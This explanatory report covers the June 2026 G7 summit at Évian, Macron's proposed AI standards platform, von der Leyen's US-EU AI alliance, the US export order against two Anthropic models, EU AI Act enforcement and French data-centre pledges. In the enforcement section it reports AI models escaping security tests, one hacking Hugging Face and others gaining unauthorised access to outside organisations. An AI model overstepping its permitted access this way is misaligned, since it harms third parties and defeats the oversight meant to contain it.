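# The G7 summit in Évian, June 2026: Macron's call for AI regulation and von der Leyen's proposed US-Europe AI alliance

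## The summit, the two proposals and the terms needed to follow them

The 2026 summit of the Group of Seven (G7), an informal club of wealthy democracies, took place from 15 to 17 June at Évian-les-Bains, a lakeside resort in the French Alps. On the last day the leaders had lunch with the heads of the leading artificial intelligence companies. Emmanuel Macron, the French president and host, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, proposed ways for democracies to handle the technology that day.

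Macron called for international regulation of the most advanced AI systems. *G7* (Macron, 2026), the published excerpt of his closing press conference, contains his proposal for a platform on which "a number of democracies" would agree common standards and share what they learn about security risks. He also announced a ministers' meeting in September to finish the work. Von der Leyen had said earlier, at the lunch, that "the U.S. and EU need to be strong partners in AI," according to Hürriyet Daily News. Payne and Brice reported for Reuters that she gave two reasons, that the two sides already use each other's technology and that their financial systems are interconnected, so both gain if people and companies can safely use the best models.

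Five days before that lunch, the US government had ordered Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company switched both models off for every customer, including Americans.

### What the G7 is

The G7's members are the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. Six of them held the first summit at Rambouillet, near Paris, in 1975, after the oil crisis. Canada joined a year later, and Russia was a member from 1998 until the others suspended it in 2014 for annexing Crimea. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?*, the seven economies together produced about $55 trillion in 2025, some 45 percent of world output.

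The EU attends every G7 summit but is not one of the seven members. It is represented by the president of the Commission and the president of the European Council, the body in which the leaders of the EU member states meet. In 2026 these were von der Leyen and António Costa, so nine leaders sat at the table. The EU never holds the G7 presidency because it is a bloc of 27 countries and not a nation, according to a Reuters guide to the summit published by Malay Mail (2026). Von der Leyen could make a proposal at Évian and agree to texts there, but she could not set the agenda and cannot host a later summit to bring the idea back.

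The presidency matters a lot because the G7 has no permanent secretariat and no legal existence. It passes to another country each January. Italy held it in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026, and the United States follows in 2027. The presiding government hosts the summit, organises the ministers' meetings, decides which outsiders to invite and supplies the resources, as the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026) sets out. Macron therefore had about six months after Évian to use the presidency to promote his platform before the United States took over.

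Most of the negotiating happens before the leaders arrive. Each leader has a personal envoy, known as a sherpa, and the sherpas draft the texts over several months. Kirton (2026), in *Promising but Precarious Prospects for the G7 Evian Summit’s Significant Performance*, followed this preparation for the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto. The sherpas met at Versailles in January, at Aix-en-Provence in March to settle the agenda, and at Toulouse from 19 to 22 May to finalise drafts, with one more meeting due in Évian on the eve of the summit. Any text on AI drafted by the end of the Toulouse meeting predated Washington's order against Anthropic, which came three weeks later and used export law against a particular AI model.

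The texts G7 leaders sign are not legally binding. According to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven*, their decisions still carry weight because the members are powerful enough that other countries and international organisations look to them. The G7 Research Group tries to measure how far governments keep their commitments. By May 2026 it had scored the members at 80 percent on 20 selected commitments from the previous summit, at Kananaskis in Canada, compared with a long-run average of 78 percent. On one of the 20, a roadmap for critical minerals markets, the score was 25 percent. Such averages depend on which commitments the researchers pick and how demanding those are, but they suggest that a G7 text is worth more than its lack of legal force implies, and so that it matters whether a proposal gets into one.

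### Three days, one lunch on AI

*Program for the 2026 G7 Evian Summit* (2026), published by the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, gives France's timetable for the summit.

| Day | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 15 June | 19:30 | Working dinner on major international challenges |
| Tuesday 16 June | 9:00 | Session on Ukraine and the security of Europe |
| | 12:00 | Session and working lunch on the Middle East |
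| | 15:00 | Session on partnerships and international solidarity |
| | 18:30 | Gala dinner |
| Wednesday 17 June | 9:00 | Session on balanced and sustainable growth |
| | 12:30 | Working lunch on deploying AI safely, fast and efficiently |
| | 14:30 | Close of the summit |
| | 15:00 | Macron's press conference |

The leaders discussed AI in the last of the six working sessions, a two-hour lunch scheduled to end half an hour before the press conference. That left them too little time to turn the conversation into an agreed text.

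The official priorities give the same impression. The French Foreign Ministry's *G7* (2026) named seven: balanced growth, development partnerships, critical minerals, protecting children online, drug trafficking, cancer, and the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. It mentioned AI only in the section on children online, in a reference to an earlier Paris summit. France had left most of the AI work to the digital ministers, who met in Paris on 29 May and made 22 commitments, five of them on secure AI by Kirton's count.

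*Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that the agenda was thin because France left out every subject on which the United States would not engage or was likely to take a position the others could not accept. These subjects included climate change, the future of the trading system and broad rules for digital technology. Macron had even changed the date of the summit so that it would not clash with celebrations of Donald Trump's birthday on 14 June.

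Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI on last day* (2026) reported that most of the meetings went to the US-Iran war and the war in Ukraine, and Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, told reporters much the same. The United States and Iran had announced a deal to end their war just before the summit opened, and the other leaders wanted to know what was in it. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, came for the Tuesday morning session. The leaders spent Wednesday morning on France's chosen theme for its presidency, economic imbalance, which French officials summed up as China producing too much, America consuming too much and Europe investing too little. In his closing address, Macron reached AI only after Ukraine, the Middle East, development, Ebola, cancer, the world economy, minerals and child protection.

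AI took up few of the summit's hours, but the guest list for the lunch included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the three leading AI companies. Euronews (2026) noted beforehand that no earlier G7 had brought them together. Their attendance helps to explain why two ideas without any agreed text drew so much notice.

Five partner countries also took part: Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea. France had included them in the sherpas' preparations, and Chatham House estimates that they joined at least half the sessions, including the AI lunch. Kenya came in place of South Africa. Trump had threatened to boycott the summit if South Africa attended. The leaders of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates came for the talks on the Middle East. China was not invited, although Macron had arranged a videoconference with it on 11 June about economic imbalances.

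Some lists of participants name the wrong Japanese prime minister. The G7 Research Group's *List of business leaders participating in the working lunnch* (2026), dated two days before the summit, names Shigeru Ishiba. *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton, 2026) confirms that Sanae Takaichi attended, at her first G7 summit. All nine leaders stayed for the full three days.

### Four terms

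A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write, program, translate and analyse, whereas older systems did one job each. As more capable models appear, an older one can stop being a frontier model within months. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were three days old when the US order arrived. DW described Fable 5 as widely available to the public and Mythos 5 as mostly restricted to vetted organisations. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 runs with some of the safeguards lifted.

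An export control is a legal power to restrict the supply of goods, software or technology to foreign countries or people. For example, a company may need a licence to ship goods abroad. The law also covers "deemed exports", in which a company gives a foreigner access to controlled technology without anything crossing a border. The order of 12 June could therefore apply to foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

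Tech sovereignty is a country's or bloc's ability to use and control key technology without needing another state's permission. Politicians and companies stress different parts of that definition. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) quoted the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, saying that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, wanted a standard that "guarantees ownership of models, data, and local compute" (compute means the chips and data centres on which AI runs). A reliable foreign supplier could provide the access Carney described, but not the ownership Gomez wanted. Von der Leyen tried to combine the two. In *Statement by President von der Leyen with President Costa* (von der Leyen, 2026), she said as the summit opened that Europe wanted its own AI future, built with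 trusted partners and not in isolation.

Pre-release testing checks a model for dangerous abilities before it goes on the market. Von der Leyen compared it with the checks on aircraft and medical devices, and asked the G7 countries to share information and have their independent evaluators work together. Some of this already happens. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get round Fable 5's safeguards. The US still issued its order three days after the release. Tests can show what a model does under attack, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and two governments may reach different decisions from the same results.

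### How a government can switch off a model abroad

Fable 5 runs on servers that Anthropic or a cloud company operates, and customers receive only its answers, not a copy of the model. They can type into a web page or have their software send text automatically through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program make requests of another. Each request includes the model's name and a code that identifies the account. The servers check both, run the model and return an answer.

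To switch the model off, the provider changes that check so that the servers refuse requests for it. The provider can do this for one account, one country or everybody within minutes, without touching the customer's machines. A government with power over the company can therefore cut off users in Paris or Toronto even if it has no power in France or Canada. Anthropic received its order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and announced the shutdown the same day.

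Cutting off only foreigners is much harder. A provider can usually see an account, a payment card and a rough location, none of which proves citizenship. A customer in Chicago may employ engineers from India, and much of the traffic comes from automated tools that relay requests from many people. Greenberg Traurig warned companies that such indirect use could also count as an export. Anthropic did not try to sort its users by nationality. Its other models kept running, so customers could move their work to a weaker one.

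A customer who holds the model's files does not depend on the developer for access. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for download; others install a private copy on a client's own machines. In either case, requests to the model don't go through the developer, so the developer can't refuse them. A government can forbid new downloads, updates or technical support, but the copy already in Paris will keep working. Its owner has to pay for the chips, power and staff, and the model will slowly fall behind newer ones.

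Holding a model's files solves the problem of dependence but makes misuse harder to stop. Nobody can recall a published model if it turns out to help criminals attack banks, or keep it from the authoritarian governments that Macron named as the danger. The remote switch that frightened Europeans also lets a developer stop misuse. That is why the talk at Évian turned to access through "trusted partners", as Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported. Approved foreign users would get the best American models, and Americans would keep control of the switch.

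### Main events, February 2025 to December 2026

- 10 February 2025: Macron addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris, in a speech that the French government's archive published as Macron (2025), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*.
- 17 June 2025: At Kananaskis the G7 leaders adopt a statement on AI and prosperity, G7 (2025), which is mostly about getting businesses and governments to use AI.
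- February 2026: India hosts the next international AI summit, in Delhi.
- Early June 2026: Trump signs an executive order on oversight of advanced AI, and the European Commission presents its Tech Sovereignty package.
- 9 June 2026: Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- 12 June 2026: The US government orders Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone.
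- 15 June 2026: The Évian summit opens. Stanciuc (2026), in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch built on other people’s*, puts that year's pledges at Choose France, the president's annual event for foreign investors, at €93 billion, and reports a plan by the Japanese group SoftBank to spend up to €75 billion on data centres.
- 17 June 2026: The leaders lunch with the AI executives; von der Leyen and Macron make their proposals.
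- 1 July 2026: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 return to service, by the account that Lawfare, a US legal publication, gave in October.
- 6–7 July 2026: The United Nations holds its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, calls it the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on the subject.
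- September 2026: The month Macron had named for ministers to finalise the platform.
- 9 November 2026: The French presidency publishes the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety and security.
- 31 December 2026: France's G7 presidency is due to end, with the United States next in the chair.

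## Attempts by democracies to agree on AI rules before the summit

Macron first tried to set up a standing international body on AI in December 2018, when he and Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, announced a panel modelled on the one that reviews climate science for governments. The first Trump administration worried that the panel would hold back American companies, and the United States was the last G7 member to join, in May 2020. The US chief technology officer, Michael Kratsios, presented membership as a way for democracies to counter China's use of AI.

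The panel had by then become the Global Partnership on AI, which started work in June 2020 with 15 members, including the EU. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly rich countries, hosted the secretariat, and expert centres in Montreal and Paris supported the research. The experts wrote reports on responsible AI, data, innovation and the future of work, which governments could use or ignore. In July 2024 the partnership, which had never set any rules, merged with the OECD's own AI work, and its membership rose to 44.

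### A transatlantic council and a G7 code

The EU and the United States set up the Trade and Technology Council in June 2021, partly to repair relations after the trade disputes of Trump's first term. Senior ministers and commissioners met about twice a year. Their AI work was mostly about measurement, and in December 2022 they published a joint roadmap for judging whether an AI system is trustworthy. They added a glossary of 65 terms in May 2023. Europe was writing a law while the United States relied on voluntary guidance, so without shared definitions a company might have had to test the same model against two meanings of the same word.

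At the EU-US Trade and Technology Council's last meeting before Trump returned to office, held in Leuven in April 2024, the two sides agreed that the EU's new AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute would exchange views on how to evaluate models. Neither side had promised to accept the other's test results, so there was little to keep the work going once one government lost interest. Von der Leyen made much the same proposal at Évian when she asked for independent evaluators to work together.

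The G7 instead addressed AI developers directly. Its leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May 2023, and that October they issued an 11-point code of conduct for organisations building advanced AI. The code doesn't provide for inspections or penalties. Under the code, developers should test models before and after release, have outsiders do some of the testing, and publish what the models can and can't do. They should also share information about incidents, protect model weights from theft, and help people recognise AI-generated content.

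A reporting scheme for the Hiroshima process followed in February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers, so readers can compare companies on what they choose to disclose. The French government, in *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique* (2026), a press pack for the digital ministers' meeting in May, described the Hiroshima process as the main multilateral mechanism for governing AI. The description is fair, but there were few other multilateral mechanisms.

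Governments have a decent record of keeping G7 promises on AI. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, put average compliance with the AI and quantum commitments of the 2018 and 2025 summits at 74 percent, and US compliance at 76 percent. Compliance with the digital commitments made at Kananaskis averaged 91 percent. But the Kananaskis text mostly promoted the use of AI, which the members wanted anyway. The scores also cover only governments, and the Hiroshima code depends on companies following it.

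### Four summits and a change of policy in Washington

A separate series of AI summits, involving more countries, began in Britain in 2023. None of the main texts is legally binding.

| Summit | Who signed the main text | What they undertook |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | To identify the risks of frontier AI together, develop policies to match and keep meeting |
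| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU | To work towards compatible approaches to AI governance and link their public AI safety institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India but not the US or UK | To promote open, inclusive and ethical AI, avoid market concentration and consider energy use and jobs |
| Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | To cooperate voluntarily on access to AI, skills, and secure and trustworthy systems |

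Bletchley put extreme dangers on the diplomatic agenda. The French government's summary of the risks identified there includes loss of control over software and its use to design biological weapons, next to more immediate problems such as errors, discrimination and the effect on jobs. Seoul went furthest in practical terms. The whole G7 signed its two declarations, which led to a network of the institutes that test models for governments. In a separate set of commitments, 16 companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable and not to release a model if they couldn't keep it below them. The companies set those levels themselves. (The press pack misdates Seoul to March 2024. It also places the launch of the Hiroshima process at the Paris summit of 2025, when only the reporting scheme was new.)

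At the Paris summit, France changed the theme from safety to action, and investment announcements took up much of the attention. Von der Leyen (2025), in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, defended the EU's AI Act as a single set of safety rules in place of 27 national ones. She also promised to cut red tape, which led to changes in the Act the following year. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the same audience that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement, but for different reasons. The British government thought it lacked practical detail on global governance and dealt too lightly with national security, so a stronger text might have persuaded Britain to sign, though certainly not the United States.

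American policy had changed three weeks earlier. In October 2023 President Joe Biden had signed an order requiring developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. That June his administration removed "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, and the international network later did the same. Kratsios, back in government as Trump's science adviser, led the American delegation to Delhi and told the summit that the administration rejected global governance of AI.

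The United States still signed at Delhi, as it had at Kananaskis. It would endorse texts about adoption, trust and growth, but not anything that looked like a common regulator. It also kept its own powers over AI companies. In June 2026 Trump created a voluntary framework for early government access to new models, and the order that cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed about ten days later. Voluntary codes gave the other governments no say in that decision. Full compliance with the Hiroshima code would not have changed this, because the code does not cover when a government may withdraw a model from its allies.

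### What the AI Act requires of general-purpose models

Unlike these voluntary texts, the EU's AI Act is binding. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers companies anywhere in the world that put AI on the European market. France had pushed for lighter rules on general-purpose models in the final negotiations. The duties that remained depend mainly on how much computation was used to train the model.

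Computer scientists measure the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Providers of such models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets out.

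Above a second threshold, 100 times higher, the law presumes that a model carries "systemic risk", meaning a risk, arising from the most powerful capabilities, of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights. *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, gives the figure as more than 10^25 operations. A rough estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights times the number of text fragments, called tokens, in the training data. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion weights would be just over the threshold if trained on 20 trillion tokens (about 1.2 × 10^25 operations) and just under it if trained on 15 trillion.

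The threshold is easy to check but measures danger only indirectly, since a smaller model trained by better methods may be more capable than a larger, older one. The Act therefore lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk and revise the criteria as the technology develops. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that its guidance on these rules is not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

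A provider whose model crosses the line must notify the Commission. It then has four continuing duties under Article 55, the text of which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* and other reprints:

- evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave, and document the results;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, sale or use;
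- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible remedies;
- protect the model and the machines it runs on against cyberattack.

These duties are broad, so the EU published a more detailed code of practice in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Signing is optional, but unlike the Hiroshima code, this one has a law behind it, so a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act.

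Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine for these providers as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

### Enforcement, and what the EU postponed

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, the Commission could investigate, order changes and impose fines only from 2 August 2026, six and a half weeks after the Évian summit. When a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, was asked in May about access to an earlier Mythos model, he said the Commission would obtain it "if needed" once these powers started, according to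 IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Europe was therefore the only participant at the summit with a binding law of this kind, but it could not yet compel American companies to comply with it.

The powers that took effect in August are extensive on paper. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows officials evaluating a model to demand its source code, its weights and access to the computers that host it, up to the level the company's own employees have. They can require the company to switch off logging so that it can't see how they test the model. The company gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it. In urgent cases the Commission can act before opening formal proceedings, and can keep a model off the European market if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent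 breach of the Act.

In June, European leaders needed access to American models. The Commission can bar an American model from Europe, but the EU's AI Act gives it no way to make an American company supply one.

The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office and the national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office has also opened a complaints channel and a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

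Its first case arose before the powers took effect. In July OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. Anthropic said the same month that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. European officials told reporters that both companies had informed them before going public, according to Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Gao Ya (高雅, 2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true, since the Act requires companies to report to the AI Office, not to Parliament.

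The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Most of the questions concerned safety and copyright, Regnier told AFP, as reported in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

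Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape from testing, and the answer is uncertain. Article 55 mentions risks arising from a model's development, which suggests that it does. But the duty falls on a "provider", a term the Act ties to placing a model on the market, and a model under test may not be on the market yet.

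By late November the Commission had gone back to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to press reports relayed by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk also described an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to move on from questions to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The Act shares this weakness with the voluntary schemes until the Commission starts checking providers' answers.

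While this part of the law took effect, the EU delayed another. In July 2026 it adopted an amending law, widely called the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on the 27th. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national supervisory bodies being late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. By early December 2026 the position was as follows:

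| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

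The law also softened a duty on companies, which must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it. Rules requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI and deepfakes to carry labels took effect on 2 August 2026, although providers of systems already on sale had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to the systems' output.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) confirms that the amendments did not change the duties on general-purpose models, the kind discussed at Évian, though commentators often describe the whole Act as delayed. The delays fall mainly on rules that depend on national authorities, many of which were not ready. Gao noted that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point for market surveillance would be.

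### The French presidency's texts of May 2026

France had wanted some of this to spread beyond Europe. In its press pack, it called the AI Act a protective framework that should now have influence abroad, so that no company could gain an advantage from looser rules elsewhere. It also called AI safety a global common good and promised "strong and common" G7 language on the subject. In the same document, France conceded that international discussions since 2024 had turned more towards innovation than safety.

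The digital ministers met at the French finance ministry on 29 May. Kratsios represented the United States, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for tech sovereignty, represented the EU. Brazil, India, Kenya, South Korea and Switzerland took part as guests. The officials had been negotiating since February, in four working meetings and three shorter sessions.

The resulting G7 declaration does not mention the AI Act or a global common good. France did get an explicit list of dangers. The ministers recognised that malicious actors may misuse AI for cyberattacks and to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, and agreed that governments need to understand advanced AI. They described their response as "a pro-innovation approach". On safety, their undertakings were modest:

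- They endorsed a revised version of the Hiroshima reporting scheme and efforts to bring in more participants.
- They agreed to start discussions, with the OECD and the network of government testing institutes, on making different methods of risk assessment easier to compare.
- They planned further talks among national experts on detecting AI-generated content, for which France offered a free tool that combines several detectors.

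The ministers were more specific about adoption. They announced an online tool to help small firms judge whether they are ready for AI. They also announced a common vocabulary for describing how "open" a model is, since companies use the word for anything from a fully published system to one with only its weights available.

They also supported common principles for protecting children online. The French minister, Anne Le Hénanff, argued that these would make it possible to demand far more of the platforms, according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026). The hardest subject was the environmental impact of computing. The Americans accepted a passage on energy and resource use that included voluntary sharing of good practice, but Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online* reported that France would have liked to go further. Le Hénanff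 still called it "a huge step", because at the start of the talks the United States had not accepted that the subject needed discussing.

Two days earlier, the national cybersecurity agencies had met in Paris, hosted by France's ANSSI. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) set four priorities for the year: encryption that can withstand quantum computers, the risks to and from advanced AI, telecoms networks, and small businesses. The agencies were concerned about criminals using AI models to find and exploit software flaws, and about attacks on the models themselves, such as corrupting their training data. They recommended patching the most serious flaws faster and suggested that countries look to international standards for securing models.

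The group already had two results from work done under Canada's presidency. Canada had negotiated a statement that guides medium-sized and large organisations through the move to quantum-resistant encryption. Germany and Italy had negotiated a list, published in mid-May, of the minimum information about components that should accompany an AI system. Like the ingredients on a food packet, this information lets customers check whether they have a component that turns out to be unsafe. Each government decides whether companies must supply it. The agencies planned a second meeting for the autumn, to finish their work before the United States takes over the group in 2027.

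## France's campaign for AI investment: Choose France and the SoftBank data centres

The day after the digital ministers met in Paris, the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced that it would spend up to €75 billion building data centres in France with up to 5 gigawatts (GW) of capacity. Developers state a data centre's size as electrical power because the power supply limits how many computer chips it can run. One gigawatt is about what a large nuclear reactor produces.

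Macron had been courting such investors since early 2025. On the eve of the AI Action Summit that February, he announced €109 billion in pledges for AI in France, including €20 billion from Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager. At Choose France in May 2025, a consortium led by MGX, an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates, presented Campus IA, a computing site at Fouju, south-east of Paris. The other partners are the American chip designer Nvidia, the French AI company Mistral and Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank. Marquet (2026) puts the site at 70 hectares and 1.4 GW, and its cost at between €8 billion and €50 billion. Fouju has about 650 inhabitants, according to Médias24's *En Seine-et-Marne, un gigantesque projet de centre de données* (2026).

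### €93 billion at Versailles

Choose France events before 2025 brought in €46.9 billion in pledges, according to France Diplomatie (2025). The 2025 event added €40.8 billion. On 1 June 2026, at Versailles, Macron presented 71 projects worth €93 billion, more than the eight earlier events combined. The *9th Summit Press Kit* (2026) from Business France, the government's investment agency, says the projects will create more than 15,600 jobs.

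SoftBank accounts for almost half of the €93 billion, Rose and Bridge (2026) reported for Reuters. The total includes only the first phase of SoftBank's plan, worth €45 billion. Brookfield raised its pledge by €10 billion, to as much as €30 billion. Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, promised more than €8 billion, and MGX and Bpifrance promised about €7.5 billion for a second Campus IA site. Verne and Ardian plan to spend up to €5 billion on a campus designed as an AI gigafactory, the EU's name for a very large, publicly supported computing site. Data centres make up more than four-fifths of the total.

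Some reports give a higher figure than the government does. *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges* (Chang, 2026) puts AI and data-centre pledges alone at more than the government's total for all pledges. The two figures are consistent if Chang counts SoftBank's full €75 billion, which would bring the data-centre pledges to about €110 billion.

### The SoftBank plan

Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder, says the project began in Tokyo in April, when Macron asked him whether he could do something in France in time for 1 June. Son first offered 2 GW and then raised the offer to 5 GW by text message, according to *President Macron and SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son Deliver Joint Statement in Paris* (2026), a transcript of their appearance at the Élysée. Two months is little time to plan a project this large, which may be why so much of it was still undecided when they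 announced it.

SoftBank Group (2026) promises 3.1 GW by 2031 in the first phase, at three sites in Hauts-de-France, the country's northernmost region.

| Site | Capacity | Main partner | Position at the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunkirk (Loon-Plage) | About 1.7 GW, the remainder after the other two | The port authority; Schneider Electric for the factories | Site identified |
| Bosquel | 1 GW | Sesterce, a data-centre company | Joint venture selected to develop the site |
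| Bouchain | 400 MW | EDF, the state-owned electricity company | SoftBank is preferred bidder |

SoftBank will hold the majority of the Bosquel venture. It has also promised a €10 million fund there to encourage local firms and schools to use AI (SoftBank Group, 2026). SoftBank and the French equipment maker Schneider Electric plan two factories at the port of Dunkirk, one for enclosures and one for the modules that supply data centres with power. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will help develop the projects.

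Macron said on 1 June that 3 GW, and with it €45 billion, was "already secured". That is an overstatement for at least Bouchain, where EDF described SoftBank as its preferred bidder. Technical and environmental studies are still to be done there, and EDF will sign the final lease only once the project has its permits. The remaining €30 billion is even less certain. ActuIA's *SoftBank in France* (2026) treats it as conditional on an extension of the project. The money would pay for another 1.9 GW at sites SoftBank has not named, although Son said the company was evaluating a further 3 GW.

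SoftBank does not intend to pay for all this itself. Son described the method as project finance, in which lenders rely on the income from a particular site rather than on its owner's other assets. That income would come from hyperscalers, the large cloud companies that rent out computing power. Lenders will therefore want to see contracts with those companies, but SoftBank named no customers in its announcement.

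Son also said the cost would be close to $750 billion including chips and systems, a figure Quartz (2026) repeated, citing CNBC. That looks far too high. It implies $150 billion per gigawatt, whereas SoftBank's Ohio project could cost $500 billion for 10 GW, or $50 billion per gigawatt, according to *SoftBank plans up to €75 billion investment in French AI centers* (Berthelot, 2026). At the Ohio rate, the French sites would cost about $250 billion. On either estimate, the €75 billion covers only a fraction of the cost of working AI data centres, and someone else would have to pay for the chips.

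Berthelot also raised doubts about SoftBank's finances. The company has committed more than $60 billion to OpenAI and is helping to build the $500 billion Stargate network of American data centres. It had wanted to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI shares, but some lenders hesitated, and by late May it was discussing a loan of as little as $6 billion.

### What €45 billion buys

The first phase costs €45 billion for 3.1 GW, or €14.5 billion per gigawatt. Other French projects have very different costs per gigawatt. Telecompaper's *Data4 confirms EUR 5 bln data centre project in Hauts-de-France* covers a campus at Escaudain by Brookfield-owned Data4. Stan (2026), in *Orange and Morrison plan EUR 3bn French data centre venture*, describes a venture between the French telecoms group Orange and the New Zealand fund manager Morrison.

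| Project | Investment | Capacity | Cost per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data4, Escaudain | €5bn | 700 MW | €7.1bn |
| Orange and Morrison | €3bn | 400 MW | €7.5bn |
| Verne and Ardian | up to €5bn | 500 MW | €10bn |
| SoftBank, first phase | €45bn | 3.1 GW | €14.5bn |
| Nebius, Béthune | over €8bn | 240 MW | €33bn |

Nebius will run its own cloud service at Béthune, so its figure probably includes the computers. The other figures look more like the cost of a building with power and cooling. It is not clear why SoftBank's costs twice as much as Data4's. These differences make the headline totals a poor guide to how much computing power France will get.

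The three sites' annual electricity use can be estimated by assuming that they draw at most 3.1 GW, and 80 percent of that on average, over the 8,760 hours in a year.

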